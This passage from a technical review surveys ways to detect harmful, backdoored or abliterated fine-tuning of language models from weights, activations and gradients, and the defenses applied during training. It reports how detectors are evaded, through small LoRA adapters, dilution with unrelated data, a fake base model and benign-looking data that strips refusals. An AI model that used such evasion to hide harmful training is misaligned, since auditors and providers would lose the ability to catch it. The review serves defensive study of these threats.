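Here σ₁ is the largest singular value. An update with singular values 3 and 1 has a stable rank of 10/9, or about 1.1, because one direction dominates, while an update with singular values 2 and 2 has a stable rank of 2. The third group measures direction by comparing each update's main singular vectors with those of an average healthy adapter. In the final classifier, the coefficients of the direction statistics were about ten times as large as those of the shape statistics and thirty times as large as those of the size statistics. Paul also found that size tracked the number of training steps but couldn't be used to identify the objective.

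The classifier separated healthy adapters from the others with an AUROC of 1.00 on 11 adapters that it hadn't seen, and it did equally well on all six comparisons between pairs of categories. But Paul made every healthy adapter by supervised training and every other adapter by DPO or steering, so a classifier that recognized only the training method would also score 1.00. The DPO runs also shared one random seed, while the healthy runs used several. Paul could have fixed the main problem by training some healthy adapters by DPO with the labels in the right order.

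The fairest comparison is between the two inverted sets, which shared the method and all the settings. Its AUROC was also 1.00, but on only five test adapters. If three were of one kind and two of the other, random guessing would rank them perfectly one time in ten. Better evidence came from an analysis that used no labels. Paul found the axis along which the full weight differences of the DPO adapters varied most, and the two objectives fell on opposite sides of it. An adapter's position on this axis was almost uncorrelated with its number of steps. However, the two sets of conversations covered different topics, so the axis may partly reflect topic.

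When Paul trained the classifier on DPO adapters and tested it on steered ones, the AUROC was 0.00 because it rated every steered adapter as healthier than every DPO adapter. Steering writes a direction straight into the matrices, so the update has essentially one direction, while gradient descent spreads its changes over many. The classifier had learned only the gradient descent pattern. The steered adapters were also broken. They made the model repeat meaningless tokens, and GPT-4o judged none of 300 answers harmful. The test is good evidence that a classifier can fail badly on an unfamiliar method, but it provides little evidence about working attacks made with one.

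Training on inverted harmlessness made the model less safe. Its average ASR on the 330 harmful requests from the 2023 experiments was 26.6%, compared with 15.3% for inverted helpfulness and 11.2% for healthy adapters. The classifier's score correlated with ASR at 0.72 over 24 adapters, but nearly all the scores were close to 0 or 1, so, as with TRACE, the correlation mostly reflects the difference between two groups.

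In Bao and colleagues' comparison, a spectral detector based on Paul's study reached AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.68 in the four main tests. That isn't a fair measure of Paul's method, because their version used one layer instead of all 28 and left out the direction statistics that had mattered most.

### WeightWatch and the inputs that trigger new behavior

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the same decomposition to monitor a fine-tuned model rather than classify it. Their method, WeightWatch, runs while people use the model and flags requests that trigger behavior the fine-tuning added.

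The method starts from what a weight difference does. If a layer multiplies its input a by the weights W, fine-tuning changes the output by ΔW·a. The decomposition of ΔW turns this into a sum over directions:

$$\Delta W\,a = \sum_i \sigma_i\,(v_i \cdot a)\,u_i$$

The vectors u with the largest σ are the directions in which fine-tuning can change the layer's output most. In each layer, Zhong and Raghunathan take the top 20 from each of the two matrices that write the attention and feed-forward results into the hidden state. This requires no harmful examples or training data.

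They then calibrate by running ordinary conversations through the model and recording, for each direction, the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's hidden state. Afterwards they flag any request whose similarity falls outside a direction's recorded range. For example, if one direction's range is −0.12 to 0.15 after 50,000 conversations, a request with a similarity of 0.41 is suspicious because none of those conversations produced a similarity that high.

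On any one direction, the nth ordinary conversation falls outside the range of the earlier ones only if its value is the lowest or highest of all n, which has a probability of 2/n. With t directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about 2t/n, or 4% for 1,000 directions and 50,000 conversations. This bound assumes that new conversations resemble the ones used for calibration.

The false positive rate was below 1% for every backdoored model, both on ordinary conversations and on exam questions. Zhong and Raghunathan report that the method flagged 93% to 100% of the outputs that followed a trigger, across nine kinds of backdoored model, but their own results show that it flagged only 67% for a LoRA model with several triggers. They attribute this to two of the trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", being common in the calibration conversations. When they repeated the training with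 rare trigger words, the method still flagged only 70%, so common words can't be the main reason.

They also tested models that had gone through unlearning, which is training meant to make a model forget a topic. WeightWatch flagged 36% to 95% of requests about that topic.

These directions can give some idea of what a model was trained on. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million conversations through three popular chat models and had another model describe what the most extreme conversations for each direction had in common. Qwen 2.5 had 26 directions linked to emoji, compared with two for Llama 3.1 and one for OLMo. Qwen also used emoji more often, in 50% of answers to suitable prompts, against 6% for Llama and 26% for OLMo. The lack of a direction for a topic is weaker evidence that the topic was missing from training. Political content made up 2% to 4% of a sample of OLMo's training data,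 but none of the descriptions of its directions mentioned politics.

WeightWatch could therefore help an auditor find harmful training, but only if the calibration conversations include requests that bring out the harmful behavior, because otherwise there is nothing extreme to read. Bao and colleagues tested a checkpoint score based on the method and got AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66. Their score was again an adaptation. It left out the hidden states and used different matrices, because their adapters didn't change the ones WeightWatch reads.

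### Checkpoint scores for edited and backdoored models

*Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) builds a better checkpoint score from the same decomposition. It studies abliteration, which edits the weights directly to remove the direction on which refusals depend. The paper's weight score is the share of an update's squared size that lies in its largest singular direction, averaged over the middle layers. For each layer, this share is 1 divided by the stable rank, so singular values of 3 and 1 give 0.9, while 2 and 2 give 0.5.

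The score separated 57 public models without refusals from 37 benign fine-tunes and merges with an AUROC of 0.90, or 0.95 when combined with a measurement of hidden states. On model families that Hurtado left out when setting the threshold, the weight score alone caught 72% of the edited models and wrongly flagged 11% of the benign ones. Adding the hidden-state measurement raised the share of edited models caught to 90% with the same false positive rate.

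The score responds to any edit concentrated in one direction, including one that strengthens refusals, and the benign group contained no models with such edits. Like TRACE and WeightWatch, it also depends on the base model being genuine. In Hurtado's tests, an uploader who named an already abliterated model as the base escaped detection without further training.

Results for backdoored adapters conflict. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, took five spectral statistics from each of four attention matrices. A classifier trained on those 20 statistics identified every backdoored adapter in three families of models with 2 to 3 billion weights. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that the size of the update alone perfectly separates backdoored adapters from benign ones. *SilentCall* (2026)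 found that poisoned models moved further from the base model than benign models trained with the same recipe, even after the same number of steps.

In TRACE's backdoor test, though, update size gave AUROCs between 0.125 and 0.50, and backdoored models tended to have smaller updates than clean ones. Update size also depends on the training settings, so a threshold that works perfectly on one set of adapters may get the classes backwards on another. Public adapters from many people would be a much harder test than adapters from one laboratory with one training recipe.

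### Benign data that weakens refusals

None of the three main studies reports a test on benign data chosen or built to weaken refusals. TRACE came closest by accident, because its benign reference data included GSM8K, the maths problems that weakened refusals in *RefusalGuard*. Since that kind of training is non-harmful by TRACE's definition, a model that lost its refusals this way should get a low score.

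A larger TRACE experiment used 10,000 examples per model but left out the most relevant data. The researchers took its benign examples from the Tulu 3 collection after removing the sources for safety, jailbreaks, refusals and open-ended chat. Of these, open-ended chat is closest to Alpaca and Dolly, the standard benign datasets that weaken refusals.

Paul's inverted-helpfulness adapters are a partial test in the opposite direction. Their training didn't involve harmful requests, and their ASR was only 4 points above that of healthy adapters, yet the classifier labelled them as drifted as confidently as it did the harmful ones. WeightWatch's tests used ordinary conversations to calibrate the monitor, but all the fine-tuned models had backdoors or had undergone unlearning.

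Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, supply data that would make a hard test. They take harmless Alpaca instructions, change them until the aligned model tends to refuse, and keep the original helpful answers. Training on these pairs teaches the model to answer requests it used to refuse, without any harmful content. In one experiment, they scattered four alarming keywords through each instruction. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 91% of these harmless requests before training. After training, it failed to refuse 69% of a standard set of harmful requests.

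Putting the same keywords at the end of each instruction caused about as many refusals before training (94%), but ASR after training was only 5%. Wang, Hu and colleagues explain that the model can learn to ignore words that always appear in the same place, while scattered words make it less willing to refuse in general. They used one random seed per setting, so only the large differences are reliable. For their main dataset, SafeOff, they rewrote the whole instruction and dropped any pair that a safety classifier flagged.

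Scoring a SafeOff model with TRACE would show what the score detects. A high score would mean the harmful prototype captures the switch from refusing to answering, whatever the requests are about. TRACE would catch this attack, but it might also flag a company whose customer-service data includes questions that the base model refuses too readily. A low score would mean the prototype depends on harmful content, and an attacker could remove refusals with clean data and pass the audit.

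## Reading a finished model from activation differences

TRACE uses only the weights. An auditor who can also run the suspect model can compare its hidden states with the base model's on the same prompts. Every fine-tuning run changes the hidden states as well as the weights, so a useful measure has to distinguish harmful from benign fine-tuning.

### Four measures of drift

Let h_base(x) and h_ft(x) be the vectors that one layer of the base model and of the fine-tuned model computes for the last token of a prompt x. The change is

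$$\Delta h(x) = h_{\text{ft}}(x) - h_{\text{base}}(x)$$

The simplest measure is the length of Δh, which ignores direction. If the base model's activation is (3, 1) and those of two fine-tuned models are (3, 5) and (3, −3), both have moved by 4, but in opposite directions. One might have learned to comply and the other to refuse. The length also tends to grow with the amount of training.

Another measure follows the refusal direction, the average hidden state on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) measures its drift by the cosine similarity between the original direction and the one recomputed during training. During instruction fine-tuning, the direction drifted in all three chat models tested, and most of the drift came early, some of it within one epoch. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that harmful fine-tuning turned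 a similar harmfulness direction by 54.4° on average, a cosine of about 0.58. If ordinary instruction tuning also turns the direction, an auditor can learn little from the angle without knowing how far a benign run with the same settings would have turned it.

The angle also misses changes in size. If the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrinks from (2, 0) to (0.2, 0), the cosine is still 1, even though the model now barely distinguishes the two. *RefusalGuard* therefore tracks three changes separately: harmful prompts activating the refusal region less strongly, their moving away from it, and the region changing shape. None of these would detect harm that leaves refusals intact, such as a backdoor.

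An auditor can instead compare the two models' next-token probabilities, using the KL divergence. This measure ignores any internal change that hasn't reached the output, and it doesn't show which tokens became more likely. Tracking only the probability that a response opens with a refusal fixes the second problem, but it is close to measuring refusals directly. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, that probability fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models.

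The last measure filters the change through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild a hidden state from a long list of features, only a few of which can be active at once. In the version relevant here, the encoder computes a value for every feature, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero, and the decoder turns these values back into a hidden state. Individual features often correspond to something recognizable, such as legal language or bullet points, so an auditor can drop the features for style and measure what is left. But the measure misses any change the features can't express, and an SAE trained on the base model may have no feature for something that only the fine-tuned model learned.

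### CANARY

Parekh (2026), in *CANARY*, built a detector from this filtered change. The score for a prompt is

$$S(x) = \left\| \text{Dec}(\text{mask}(\text{Enc}(\Delta h(x)))) \right\|^2$$

Enc and Dec are the SAE's encoder and decoder, and the mask sets the style features to zero. Suppose a change consists of 3 units of a punctuation feature, 1 of a medical feature and 2 of a feature for reckless advice, and the decoder's directions for these features are perpendicular and have length 1. The unfiltered score is then 9 + 1 + 4 = 14, and masking the punctuation feature reduces it to 5.

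To choose which features to mask, Parekh exaggerates the difference between the two models and looks for the features whose activity falls most. These tend to be features for formatting, punctuation and tone that are active on most text. The final score is the average over 10 to 30 unlabelled prompts from the model's domain. The method requires training the SAE once per base model, then running each prompt once through each of the two models.

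For the main test, Parekh fine-tuned Qwen2.5-0.5B on benign medical advice mixed with 1% to 20% harmful medical advice. The AUROC was 1.000 at every contamination rate. When a benign legal persona or random tokens replaced the harmful advice, the AUROC was about 0.5. At a contamination rate of 5%, three of four models reached an AUROC of at least 0.95. The fourth, SmolLM2-1.7B, reached about 0.82, and its scores varied widely even after clean training.

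Parekh also tried three ways to evade the detector on the 0.5B model: rewriting the harmful answers in clinical language, adding noise to the weight updates, and training a rank-4 LoRA adapter.

| How the model was trained | AUROC at 2% contamination | At 5% | At 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Clinical rewriting | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Added noise | 0.953 | 0.958 | 0.980 |
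| Rank-4 LoRA | 0.815 | 0.847 | 0.862 |

Parekh calls using LoRA to evade detection self-defeating, because a small adapter also limits how much harm an attacker can implant. That seems too optimistic, since other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter. LoRA is also common in ordinary fine-tuning, so the weakest row represents an everyday case more than deliberate evasion.

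### Doubts about the perfect scores

CANARY's AUROC of 1.000 measures how well it separates a candidate model's scores from those of a clean reference, not how well it sorts a large collection of unknown models. Parekh's reference is a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on benign data with the same settings. The paper describes the method as needing no labels. Nobody has to label prompts, but someone has to supply a benign run that matches the suspect one. An auditor who downloads a stranger's model rarely has that, and without it a high score could just result from longer training.

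The scores also don't respond to the contamination rate as Parekh's own theory predicts. The theory assumes that the score rises in proportion to the contamination rate r, which gives

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\,c}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where c is the rise in score per unit of contamination, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. For the 0.5B model the paper gives c ≈ 25 and σ = 0.59. At r = 0.01 the formula predicts an AUROC of about 0.62, not 1.000. The measured gap between contaminated and clean scores was 3.3 standard deviations at 1% and only 3.7 at 20%, with no steady rise in between, whereas a proportional score would have a gap 20 times as large.

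So the detector's response is all-or-nothing. A little harmful advice may be enough to trigger it, or something else may have set the contaminated runs apart from the clean ones. The clinical rewriting is evidence against writing style as the explanation. Testing the detector on several clean runs made with different data and settings would help decide between these explanations.

Parekh reports that switching off 16 SAE features in a model with 5% contamination cut its rate of harmful answers from 70% to 10%, with no loss of fluency. This would be good causal evidence that the features cause the harmful answers, but it is hard to reconcile with another of Parekh's results. Models below 7.5% contamination gave almost no harmful answers, even when the difference from the base model was exaggerated, and Parekh uses this to argue that CANARY finds what output tests miss. The two experiments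 presumably used very different prompts.

It is also unclear how much the SAE contributes, because the comparison with simpler measures covers a separate task, telling harmful prompts apart from benign and jailbreak prompts.

| Measure | AUROC on individual prompts |
|---|---|
| Length of the hidden-state change | 0.88 |
| CANARY | 0.96 |
| Divergence of output probabilities | 0.96 |
| Similarity to the refusal direction (needs labelled prompts) | 1.00 |

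The SAE beat the raw length but only matched the output probabilities, which need no SAE at all.

### The rerun with larger models

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with other methods, including CANARY, which they rebuilt from its paper's description because there was no official code. The table gives average AUROCs over four models with 7 to 8 billion weights, and includes the plain size of the weight update for comparison.

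| Test | CANARY, rebuilt | Size of weight update | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data sources and settings as TRACE's references | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Same requests, trained to comply or to refuse | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| A different harmful dataset | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| A new dataset with no shared requests | 0.73 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The rebuilt CANARY did better than guessing, but only about as well as measuring the size of the update. Bao and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and several of their choices differ from Parekh's.

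The most important difference is probably that they gave each model a single score and tested whether harmful models ranked above non-harmful ones, with no clean reference for each suspect. This is closer to what an auditor would face. They also used rank-8 LoRA adapters that changed only two attention matrices per layer, and Parekh's own results had fallen to between 0.82 and 0.86 with a small adapter. They used the same 30 prompts for every model, while Parekh drew prompts from the domain of the fine-tuning data.

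The formula differed too. Parekh subtracted the two hidden states and encoded the difference, whereas Bao and colleagues encoded each state and then subtracted. The order matters because the encoder keeps only the largest features. Suppose an SAE has two features and keeps only the larger one, and the base state is (5, 2) and the fine-tuned state is (5, 4). Encoding each state first keeps the 5 both times, so the difference is zero. Encoding the difference, (0, 2), keeps the 2 and gives a score of 4. Parekh's order is more sensitive to small changes, but it gives the encoder a kind of vector it wasn't trained on.

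Even in a faithful copy of CANARY, the score is a squared length, so training a model to refuse can raise it just as training it to comply does. That fits the rebuild's 0.66 on matched requests, where TRACE, which keeps the sign of each change, did much better. CANARY is also a preprint, and finding out how much of the gap comes from the rebuild would require the original code.

### What a model was trained on

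Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, asked what the difference contains, where CANARY asks only how large it is. They ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through the base and fine-tuned models, took the hidden states of the first five tokens at the middle layer, and averaged the difference at each position:

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \left(h_{\text{ft},j}(x_n) - h_{\text{base},j}(x_n)\right)$$

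The text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. If the average activation difference still points in a particular direction, training has added a constant bias that appears whatever the input.

The Activation Difference Lens is a set of tools for reading this vector. One tool, the logit lens, applies the model's output layer to the vector to see which tokens it favours. Another, Patchscope, inserts the vector into a prompt that makes the model repeat a word, so that the model produces the words the vector stands for. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, Patchscope gave words such as "stocks", "options" and "high", and steering with the vector made the model answer a request for a joke about a barista with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

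The logit lens treats a vector from the middle of the model as if it were already in the form the output layer takes as input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), which adapts the logit lens to look for backdoors, first estimates how the later layers would transform the vector.

Minder and colleagues tested how informative the vectors are by giving them to a GPT-5 agent, which had to identify what each of 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had between 1 and 32 billion weights. Twenty were trained on synthetic documents containing false facts, six on harmful advice that causes emergent misalignment, six to play a game with a secret word, and one on lists of numbers that gave it a preference for cats. Another model graded the agent's answers from 1 to 5.

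| What the agent had | Broad objective found (grade 2 or more) | Most details found (grade 4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences only | 82% | 24% |
| No activation differences, 50 prompts to both models | 39% | 1% |

The traces were just as readable when the fine-tuned chat model was compared with the pretrained model that the developer had turned into the chat model. This test used models trained on false facts, and the effect of their 40,000 narrow documents was still detectable among the changes from all of the developer's chat training. An auditor may therefore not need the exact parent of a suspect model.

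Minder and colleagues think the bias is a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cake, the model can lower its loss by always favouring cake. They tested this by taking the component of the fine-tuned model's hidden states along the bias and replacing it with the base model's. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models, and the loss on ordinary web text fell in two. The third, Gemma 3 1B, had changed so much that replacing almost any direction disturbed it.

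### Mixing in unrelated data

If the bias comes from what all the examples share, unrelated examples should weaken it. Minder and colleagues added up to 80,000 ordinary web documents to 40,000 false-fact documents. Even 4,000 made the traces much weaker. In Llama 3.2 1B, the traces fell to background levels, although the model also learned the false facts less well. When half of the data was unrelated, no agent averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. With two web documents for every false-fact document, steered text was almost no closer to the fine-tuning data than unsteered text, though Patchscope still found a few relevant words in Qwen.

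This matters because an attacker has an obvious reason to dilute harmful examples, though dilution doesn't remove the trace altogether. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, including Minder and Dumas, 2026) compared the two models' output scores for every possible next token, again on unrelated text. It listed the tokens whose scores had risen most at each position, then counted which tokens appeared on these lists most often. This can pick up a token that rose only from extremely unlikely to very unlikely, a change that an averaged hidden state may not reveal. The method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture up to 1:2, and it led the agent to better answers. It needs only the output scores, so it would work through an API that exposed them for both models.

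### Harm or narrowness

The Activation Difference Lens mainly detects that training was narrow. Most of the 33 models had learned something odd but not harmful, and a model trained on false tips about cakes left a clear trace. Among the six models with emergent misalignment, the agent recognized harmful training data or strange behavior from the activation differences alone in only three. The 91% success rate doesn't reflect this because of how answers were graded. For a model trained on bad medical advice, the agent earned a grade of 2 if it named either the medical topic or the bad advice, though the topic alone doesn't distinguish that model from a hospital's assistant.

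Broad training, however, left almost no trace when Minder and colleagues compared pretrained models with their chat versions. Adapting three vision-language models to biomedical images, food and satellite pictures left weak traces, which sometimes let the agent identify the domain. Many legitimate customers' fine-tuning falls into this middle range. Harmful training on dozens of topics might leave a weaker trace of its topics than training a recipe assistant would.

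The strength of a trace also depends on the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven methods to give small OLMo and Gemma models three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that each quirk appeared about equally often under every method. The quirks were still much easier to read in some models than in others. They were often hardest to read when the data was part of the developer's normal preference training or when the model had learned the quirk by imitating another model. A faint trace is therefore not evidence that the fine-tuning was benign.

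Other tools for comparing models have the same problem. A crosscoder is an SAE trained on two models at once to find features that differ between them. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports finding features that drive the trained behavior in all ten of its test models, and none when both models were identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. The second result shows that the tool doesn't find differences between identical models, but it doesn't show what the tool would find in a benign fine-tune. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) has a model describe the difference in words. On emergent misalignment, this method did worse than the Activation Difference Lens, possibly because the descriptions focused more on the format of the data than on its subject.

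Separating the effects of harmful training from those of narrow training requires a benign model trained just as narrowly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such a control for behavior. It compares each model trained partly on harmful advice with a copy trained on the same questions and the same number of examples, but with only correct advice. Parekh's clean reference does something similar for hidden states. This makes CANARY the closest test so far, but the doubts about its reference runs and the weak rerun leave the question open. For the activation lens, the same control would mean subtracting the vector for good medical advice from the vector for bad medical advice and checking whether the remainder looks the same for finance or code.

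Some evidence suggests that activation differences can help distinguish harmful fine-tuning from benign fine-tuning. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an SAE feature for a "toxic persona" that became more active as the share of incorrect answers in the training data rose, with an increase already visible at 5%. This happened with both code and health data, so the feature tracks more than the topic. Features for satire, which also affect misalignment, were much less useful for detecting bad data, so an auditor would have to know in advance which feature to watch in each base model.

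## Using the signal while training is under way

Whoever runs the training, such as a company that fine-tunes models on its customers' data, can intervene at every update, not just filter out examples before training starts. An auditor can compare weights or activations only after training has finished.

Such an intervention can protect refusals without separating harmful examples from benign ones. For example, a penalty that keeps the model's answers to harmful requests close to its original ones works without identifying which training examples are harmful. So a low ASR after training shows that a defense works, but not that it detects a signature of harmful fine-tuning.

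### Conflicting gradients

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at each step. The task gradient, g_user, comes from a batch of the customer's data, and the alignment gradient, g_align, comes from a batch of trusted safety examples that the provider holds. If their dot product is negative, a step that improves the task will, to first order, raise the alignment loss. The method then removes the conflicting part of the task gradient:

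$$c = -\frac{\langle g_{\text{align}},\, g_{\text{user}}\rangle}{\|g_{\text{align}}\|^2}, \qquad g'_{\text{user}} = g_{\text{user}} + c\, g_{\text{align}}$$

The update uses g′_user + ρ g_align, where ρ is the weight of the alignment gradient and defaults to 1. If the dot product isn't negative, the task gradient doesn't change.

Suppose g_user = (2, −6) and g_align = (1, 2). Their dot product is −10 and the squared length of g_align is 5, so c is 2. The method adds 2 × (1, 2) to the task gradient, which gives (4, −2), a vector perpendicular to g_align. Adding g_align gives a final gradient of (5, 0), while adding the two original gradients would have given (3, −4). With a learning rate of 0.01, a step along the original sum raises the alignment loss by about 0.05, while a step along the modified gradient lowers it by about 0.05. The model learns the task more slowly with the modified gradient,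 since the task loss falls by 0.10 instead of 0.30.

The alignment loss is the KL divergence between the original and current models' next-token probabilities on the safety examples. With only ten safety examples, this loss gave an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 31.5% when the alignment loss was ordinary training on refusals.

Yi and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with LoRA on sets of 1,000 examples, mixing harmful ones with film reviews labeled by sentiment. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR), as judged by Llama Guard 3.

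| Contamination rate | Ordinary training | 100 safety examples mixed into the data | SafeGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| 10% | 51.0% | 16.7% | 3.9% |
| 15% | 53.0% | 24.2% | 4.3% |
| 20% | 54.1% | 32.7% | 4.4% |
| 25% | 53.8% | 37.5% | 4.2% |

Average accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.3% with ordinary training and 93.7% with SafeGrad. Averaged over the same contamination rates, ASR fell from 53.1% to 2.9% for Llama-3-8B and from 45.5% to 5.8% for Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems was 60.0% with ordinary training and 66.2% with SafeGrad. In the paper's comparison, SafeGrad used 3.8 times as much GPU memory-time as ordinary training.

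The cosine similarity between the two gradients may also be a signature of harmful data. It was 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when 25% of the data was harmful, −0.09 at 50%, −0.13 at 75% and −0.16 at 100%. The similarity falls as contamination rises, but the values are small, and Yi and colleagues report one figure per rate without the spread between batches. If the similarity fell in a straight line between the first two values, it would reach zero at a contamination rate of about 7%, so the gradients would not conflict on average in a dataset with 5% harmful examples. They could still conflict in some batches, since about 40% of batches of ten would contain at least one harmful example.

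Small cosines also make it unclear why the method works. At a cosine of −0.05, the projection removes only 0.25% of the task gradient's squared length. Removing that small part may be what protects the model, or most of the protection may come from the alignment gradient. A run that kept the KL loss but dropped the projection would settle this, but the main experiments don't include one.

A conflict also doesn't have to mean that the data is harmful. The KL loss and its gradient are both zero at the start of training because the two models are identical. The alignment gradient appears only once the model's answers on the safety examples have begun to drift, and a conflict then means that the next step would increase the drift. Lists from Alpaca could cause this, and so could harmful answers. SafeGrad would be right to correct the update in either case, but a provider couldn't accuse the customer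 of anything because of the conflict.

### Weighting the examples in a batch

Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, do try to tell the examples apart. Their defense begins before the customer's data arrives, while the provider is still aligning the model. They add a penalty for sharpness, the difference between the loss on known harmful answers and the lowest loss on them that the model could reach by moving its weights a short distance, ρ:

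$$L_{\text{sharp}}(\theta) = L_{\text{harm}}(\theta) - \min_{\|\phi-\theta\|\le\rho} L_{\text{harm}}(\phi)$$

If the harmful loss is 2.0 and the lowest harmful loss at any weights within distance ρ is 1.4, the sharpness is 0.6. By the Taylor approximation, sharpness is about ρ times the length of the harmful gradient, so lowering the sharpness shrinks the gradients that harmful examples will later produce.

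During fine-tuning, each example gets a score that compares the probability of its target answer y with that of a generic refusal y_r. A softmax then turns the scores in a batch into weights that add up to 1:

$$r_i = \ln\frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_r \mid x_i)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_j e^{r_j}}$$

If three examples score 2, 1 and −2, their weights are 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, so the third barely affects the update. This is close to a check, based on shallow alignment, that flags requests the base model would refuse but the training answer fulfills. Nguyen and colleagues recompute the weights at every step, so the weights depend on the model's current state.

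Harmful examples generally score lower than benign ones before fine-tuning, and the gap grows during it, because benign scores rise as the model learns the task while harmful scores stay low. The loss on harmful examples also stays high, whereas ordinary training lowers it along with the benign loss. However, the main text only plots the two score distributions and gives no AUROC or error rate, so it's hard to say how many examples are misclassified.

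In the main tests, 20% of the customer's data was harmful. Nguyen and colleagues aligned the models themselves, adding the extra penalties for Antibody but not for ordinary training. They scored answers with a moderation model.

| Model and task | ASR, ordinary → Antibody | Task score, ordinary → Antibody |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, film reviews | 36.3% → 1.5% | 92.7% → 93.6% |
| Llama-2-7B, news topics | 34.6% → 1.2% | 85.4% → 87.3% |
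| Llama-2-7B, GSM8K | 23.9% → 1.2% | 10.9% → 15.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, AlpacaEval (general instructions) | 39.5% → 24.2% | 61.4% → 58.1% |
| Qwen-2-7B, GSM8K | 14.5% → 0.6% | 64.7% → 67.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B, GSM8K | 32.1% → 0.9% | 56.7% → 57.4% |

On GSM8K, Llama's attack success rate stayed at about 1% for every contamination rate from 0% to 25%, while ordinary training raised it from 2.1% to 27.9%.

Much of this protection comes from the alignment stage, which doesn't use the customer's data. For Llama on GSM8K, the sharpness penalty alone lowered ASR from 23.9% to 13.0%. Adding the example weights lowered it to 4.4%, and an extra alignment loss that trains the model to keep refusing after a harmful step lowered it to 1.2%. The example weights are the only part of the method that depends on separating examples. They also lowered maths accuracy from 16.0% to 13.8%, possibly because the softmax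 gives more weight to benign examples that are already easy for the model. In the batch above, one benign example gets nearly three times the weight of the other.

The length of the answers could account for some of the separation. As written, the score uses the probability of the whole answer, which shrinks with every token. At a probability of 0.8 per token, a fifty-token answer has a log-probability of −11.2 and a one-token answer has −0.2. Nguyen and colleagues assume similar lengths for simplicity, but film-review targets are one word and harmful answers are usually several sentences. The weakest result was on AlpacaEval, where benign answers are long too. Lisa, a method that alternates between customer data and safety data without scoring any examples, did better there, with an ASR of 11.4%. Length isn't a full explanation, since GSM8K solutions also take several sentences, and the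 AlpacaEval test used five times as many epochs and only one seed.

Nguyen and colleagues built new splits because they found overlaps between the alignment, attack and test data in a widely used version of the BeaverTails dataset. Yi and colleagues took their harmful and safety examples for SafeGrad from that version, so the method may work somewhat less well than their results suggest.

### A penalty that tightens on risky batches

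Goel and colleagues adjust how far the model may move at each step. Their loss combines ordinary training with a KL penalty for departing from a safe reference model:

$$L = (1-\beta)\,L_{\text{task}} + \beta\,L_{\text{KL}}, \qquad \beta = 0.1 + 0.8\,s$$

where s is a risk score between 0 and 1. A batch with a score of 0.05 gets β = 0.14 and trains almost normally. A batch with a score of 0.9 gets β = 0.82, so the penalty dominates.

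They tried two judges of risk. The first is a linear classifier that reads the reference model's hidden state at the last token of the request, before the model answers. It separated harmful from harmless requests with an AUROC above 0.9, or about 0.9 when it used a single early or late layer. The second is gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, which rates the model's generated answers from 1 to 5. On a sample of answers to harmful requests, the Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.95 for the classifier and 0.99 for gpt-oss-20b.

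These figures don't measure how well either judge sorts training examples. The classifier reads only the request, so it would score a harmful request as risky even if the target answer were a refusal. Its benign training examples were general instructions and maths problems, the same kinds of data as in the later fine-tuning tests, which makes the classification easier. The other judge rates what the model generates, so it could rate a harmful training example as safe as long as the model still refuses the request.

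Goel and colleagues also tested the method on their Alpaca mixtures at five contamination rates from 1% to 9%. Each cell in the table gives the lowest and highest result across those rates. The fixed constraint is the objective that applies equally to every example and limits changes to the first answer tokens.

| Model | ASR, ordinary | ASR, fixed constraint | ASR, adaptive | Win rate on Alpaca tasks, ordinary / adaptive |
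|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 63–77% | 3–7% | 1–4% | 59–66% / 53–62% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86–91% | 6–9% | 2–5% | 74–80% / 71–79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 72–83% | 6–9% | 2–5% | 63–73% / 61–74% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88–93% | 5–10% | 1–6% | 77–80% / 74–78% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 85–95% | 7–12% | 5–9% | 71–75% / 67–72% |

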